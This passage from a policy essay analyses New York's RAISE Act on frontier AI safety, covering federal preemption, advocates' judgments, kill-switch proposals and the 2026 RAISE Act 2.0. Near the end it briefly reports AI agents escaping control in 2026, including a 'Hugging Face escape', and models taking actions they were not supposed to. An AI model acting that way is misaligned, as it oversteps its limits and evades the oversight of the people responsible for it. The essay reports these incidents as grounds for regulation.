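Lasher had himself co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* noted, so his win was not a defeat for AI regulation. After winning, he promised to take no cues from either AI company. Carson had said before the vote that "we win either way". Lasher also had endorsements from Nadler, Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million on him. He was the favourite throughout, and voters had many reasons unrelated to AI to choose him.

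Calvin draws the opposite lesson. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash nearly won him a seat in Congress. That may be partly true, but $19 million of spending in his favor would also help a little-known candidate.

The result matters more for what other politicians conclude from it. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them. A state legislator who sponsors a similar bill now knows that the industry may spend millions in response, and cannot count on allies to spend twice as much.

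### Federal preemption

Federal law could still displace the RAISE Act, which is known as preemption. President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the act. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026) describes a separate task force that the department set up in November.

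An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. To do that, the administration needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, thought a federal suit against the RAISE Act was likely. As of early December 2026 there is no public sign of one, and the Justice Department has focused on other kinds of AI law. The department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems. Colorado replaced the act in May before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In August the department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, as Constantin reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

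The RAISE Act's resemblance to SB 53 is probably an advantage here, because if New York's law alone were struck down, California would still require most of the same documents from developers. But the act's focus on disclosure is also a weakness. Trump's order singles out state laws that compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and most of what remains in the RAISE Act is compelled disclosure.

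Congress is the more serious threat. Attempts to block state AI laws failed there in 2025. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a federal official, according to Capitol Releases. It would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the areas where supporters of incremental legislation would want to add duties later.

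Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan proposed "floor preemption" on 19 November, under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The RAISE Act's modesty would then make it easier to preempt. New York has no audit requirement to preserve, and its 72-hour reporting deadline would matter only if the federal deadline were longer. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law that is stricter on one point and weaker on another counts as more protective.

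None of this has passed. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any AI bill must still survive a veto by a president who wants light regulation. Unless a court intervenes in the next few weeks, the RAISE Act will take effect before Congress has settled the question.

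## A first step or an upper limit: how safety advocates judged the law

Several advocates who supported the June bill also thought it too weak. One, who reviewed the text clause by clause just after the legislature passed it, judged it insufficient on its own but an important improvement on having no law. The bill would have affected only a handful of companies. A developer could have reported a safety incident in two sentences, and the maximum fine would have been the same however much damage a model did. This supporter still saw value in making developers publish their test procedures, because outsiders could then criticise the procedures and press for better ones.

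By December 2025, advocates were trying to stop Hochul from cutting the bill down to match SB 53. More than 150 parents had asked her to sign it unchanged. Another supporter urged New Yorkers to phone her office and listed what the state stood to lose, including the release ban, the distillation clause and the larger fines. The same supporter called the differences from SB 53 small but worth having, and thought SB 53 better on some points, such as its lower casualty threshold. Defending the March text would have been a much clearer win, but the sponsors had already given up its audits and broad whistleblower protection.

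A harsher critic wanted the legislature to add mandatory independent assessment. The critic saw the act as part of a pattern in American AI safety law, in which legislators protect corporate interests and do too little to prevent a catastrophe. The critic also drew a lesson for AI from the way societies became locked into the causes of global warming. If weak rules are equally hard to replace, passing them could be worse than waiting for a chance to pass stronger ones.

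Some politicians now want far more than any of these advocates asked of New York. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a federal bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). To become law, the bill would need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump has called worst-case scenarios about AI a "hoax".

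### The case for a modest first law

The simplest argument for the RAISE Act is that some disclosure is better than none. Ben Snyder, director of state policy at the advocacy group Encode AI, said in StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) that much of what regulators and the public know about AI risks comes from information that companies volunteer, or from employees who raise concerns, sometimes damaging their own careers. A legal duty to publish is an improvement on that.

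The best objection is that disclosure can reassure people without making them safer. A legislator who sees ten published safety frameworks may conclude that the problem is under control, even though nobody outside the companies has checked them. Snyder said that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face escape had only a few days and limited access to company information. The final law would not have given them more of either. So far, though, there is little sign of false reassurance in Albany, where legislators proposed stronger bills before the law took effect.

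Incrementalists also expect a first law to create institutions that legislators can strengthen later. New York now has DIGIT, and CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that in November 2026 the state also gained a research centre, which will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether they can produce dangerous results. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), which Gounardes introduced on 15 May, would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for safety frameworks. The bill is only about a page long because the RAISE Act already defines the companies, the frameworks and the risks.

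But a weak office can become a reason for delay. DIGIT's staff may want to get the current law working before they take on more duties, and companies can ask legislators to wait for the office's first annual report in January 2028. Developers will probably have released several more generations of models by then. Nobody can test this objection yet, because DIGIT has hardly started work.

The argument for a modest law also depends on politicians staying willing to do more after it passes, rather than deciding that they have dealt with AI. In July 2026 Governor Hochul imposed a year-long moratorium on building the large data centres that AI companies need. In October she signed a law restricting companion chatbots for children, and in November she signed a five-year moratorium on sales of toys containing AI chatbots. *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026) took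 the toy moratorium as a sign that she would keep reining in AI. These measures are good evidence that the RAISE Act did not exhaust her interest in AI. They are weaker evidence that she would confront frontier developers again, since protecting children from chatbots is a much easier cause.

### The case against it

Critics of the modest approach point out that disclosure cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, wrote that companies now need only include a warning about unsafe models in their safety plans. This slightly understates the final law, which also requires large developers to follow their plans, but the criticism is otherwise fair.

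Defenders of disclosure can argue that a state cannot tell which models to block if it knows nothing about developers' tests. This is a good reason to require published safety plans, but it does not justify dropping the ban, since the June bill contained both.

Another worry is that a weak law becomes the accepted maximum once other states copy it. SB 53 had roughly this effect in December 2025, when Hochul based her rewrite on it.

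However, what politicians accept can change quickly. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. By September 2026, according to Spangler, his own proposals included kill switches. So although SB 53 was the most that New York could get in one round of bargaining, it did not set a lasting limit on the debate, even in California.

The worry about an upper limit is more serious when it concerns Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If it passed in that form, the whole country would have something like the release ban that New York gave up. But negotiators could drop the blocking power and keep the preemption. States would then lose the right to add stronger duties and gain little in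 exchange.

Critics also argue that negotiators should ask for more at the start, because opponents will bargain down any opening proposal and a modest one will end up as almost nothing. The RAISE Act fits this account fairly well. Bores began with four demands, the sponsors removed two of them before the vote, and the release ban was dropped in December.

A more demanding bill might not have produced a stronger law. SB 1047 asked for more and was vetoed, and Hochul started from SB 53 rather than the June bill, so the final law might have been the same. But if SB 53 largely determined the result, removing the audits in the spring of 2025 gained the sponsors nothing in the final text. The cut would have been worthwhile only if keeping the audits would have lost the bill its majority in the legislature or provoked a veto. The margins in both chambers make a defeat there unlikely, but a veto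 is harder to rule out.

### The stronger bills of 2026

Gounardes tried to recover the audits within two months of the final law's signing. His bill S10373, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed on 15 May, would make each large frontier developer hire a third-party verifier every year. The verifier would see unredacted documents and report on four matters:

1. Whether the developer had followed its own safety framework.
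2. Where the framework was too vague to judge.
3. Whether its redactions were lawful.
4. Whether its public statements about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's findings.

The developer could not make payment depend on the result, and neither side could hold a financial stake in the other. Until 2029 the developer could choose any verifier that met these conditions. After that it would have to choose one accredited by DIGIT. The verifier would publish a summary. DIGIT and the attorney general could see the full report, but it would be exempt from public records requests.

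On its own, this bill would have verifiers check a company against its own framework, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework would get a good report. The companion bill, S10456, addresses that gap by requiring DIGIT to adopt minimum standards by July 2028 "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The June bill also used the word "unreasonable", but under S10456 DIGIT would define it in regulations before anyone had to comply. That is a sensible answer to Hochul's complaint that the June bill lacked specificity. S10456 was still in committee in June 2026.

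Hochul raised the idea of a kill switch on 21 September 2026, at the press conference where she introduced DIGIT's first full-time employee. Such a switch, Edwards explains, would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency. Edwards called the announcement "a significant about-face" for a governor who had weakened the RAISE Act a year before. That is a little generous, because Hochul said only that the state could look into the idea. A federal bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is more definite. It would require developers to maintain the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. But this would work only on computers the developer controls, so it could not shut down copies of a model whose weights other people had already downloaded.

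New York legislators proposed going further. That September, *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* (Clark, 2026) noted a new bill that would build on the RAISE Act. At the end of October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced another, S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. The table compares its main clauses with the final law, using accounts from StateScoop and BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

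| | Final law | RAISE Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers that have spent over $1 billion on developing their models in three years |
| Outside review | Developer reports how far it used outside evaluators | State-licensed examiners evaluate safety practices and risk assessments |
| Risk assessments | Developer sends summaries of any assessments of internal use, normally every three months | Developer must assess risk every 90 days |
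| Automated AI research | No specific reporting duty | Quarterly reports on automated research and computing resources |
| Reports within 72 hours | Critical safety incidents | Also significant increases in risk or in the automation of research |
| Power to intervene | None over a model's training or release on safety grounds | DIGIT can limit computing resources; attorney general can seek orders to halt dangerous activities |
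| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million, per violation | $1 million, then $3 million, per day |

The spending test would cover a rich company that has not yet sold anything, which the revenue test misses. But its threshold is high enough that a company that spent $150 million training a single frontier model, and little else, would be exempt from the new duties.

The clauses on automated research address a danger that the June bill did not mention. Developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. If that speeds up progress enough, a company's models could become much more capable between one safety review and the next. The state would learn from quarterly reports how much of the research was automated, and would learn of a sudden change through the 72-hour rule.

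Snyder considers the examiners one of the bill's most important provisions. He wants them to have the same technical background as the companies' researchers, so that they can assess claims "without companies being able to run circles around them". The examiners would judge the quality of a developer's risk assessments, whereas the verifiers in Gounardes's May bill would mainly check whether the company had done what it said it would. Hiring examiners may be difficult, since AI companies compete for the same people and can pay a great deal.

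The boldest clause would let DIGIT limit the computing resources a developer uses for training or automated research when that was necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Neither the June bill nor the March printing contained a similar power. This clause is also the most likely to end up in court, because a company that trains its models in another state would surely argue that New York cannot regulate how many chips it uses there. DIGIT would also need enough expertise to decide when a limit was necessary, which would be difficult for such a new office.

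The attorney general's power to seek court orders would restore much of what Hochul removed from the June bill, including a way to restrict a model's deployment in New York. A first violation lasting 30 days could bring a fine of up to $30 million, the June bill's maximum for a repeat offence.

The RAISE Act 2.0 was in the Senate Rules Committee on 2 November 2026, according to BKReader. It needs to pass both chambers and get Hochul's signature. New York's two-year legislative session ends with the calendar year, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January 2027. For now, the bill is evidence of what some legislators want, but weak evidence of what can pass.

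### The 2026 incidents as a rival explanation

Supporters of incremental legislation could cite these bills as proof that the first law opened the way to stronger ones. Another explanation is that politicians were reacting to alarming behavior by AI systems in 2026 and would have done so without the RAISE Act.

A good deal of evidence supports the rival explanation. Gounardes and Wright cited recent incidents when they introduced their bill. Snyder told StateScoop that every major frontier company had had incidents in which models took actions "they really weren't supposed to". He also credited greater public awareness and the lack of a federal policy. Hochul made her kill-switch remarks after several escapes by AI agents, in the same month that executives of major AI companies called for an industry-wide slowdown.

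Congress, a rough comparison, had passed no frontier AI law, yet by September its members were proposing kill switches, federal power to block models and a ban on superintelligence. Bold proposals evidently did not require a first law. The RAISE Act also cannot have contributed by revealing the incidents, because its reporting duties do not begin until January 2027.

Gounardes proposed annual verification and minimum standards in his May bills, two months before the Hugging Face escape, so that incident cannot explain them. But he had wanted audits since March 2025. The bills show that a determined sponsor tried again to win provisions he had lost, which is part of what incrementalists predict, but they do not show that the law had persuaded anyone else.

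Most likely, the first law made stronger bills easier to write and the incidents made them easier to support. All the proposals that go well beyond the March 2025 text, such as limits on computing resources, came after the July escape. If Hochul had vetoed the RAISE Act, legislators could still have proposed such limits in 2026, but would also have had to set up an office to enforce them.

Hochul may again be the main obstacle. On 20 November 2026 she vetoed a bill requiring AI platforms to warn users that the AI's answers may be inaccurate (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). The legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously, but trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it, warning that it might be unconstitutional. Hochul raised the same concern. She objected that the bill applied to all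 generative AI "regardless of context", including artistic work that nobody expects to be factual.

That reasoning applies less well to the RAISE Act 2.0, which covers only a few very large developers. Examiners and limits on computing are also less open to a free-speech challenge than compulsory warnings. But the veto shows that a near-unanimous vote and a year of alarming news are not enough to secure Hochul's signature. She has said that AI regulation will be a key topic of her next State of the State address, the annual speech, usually in January, in which New York governors set out their plans.
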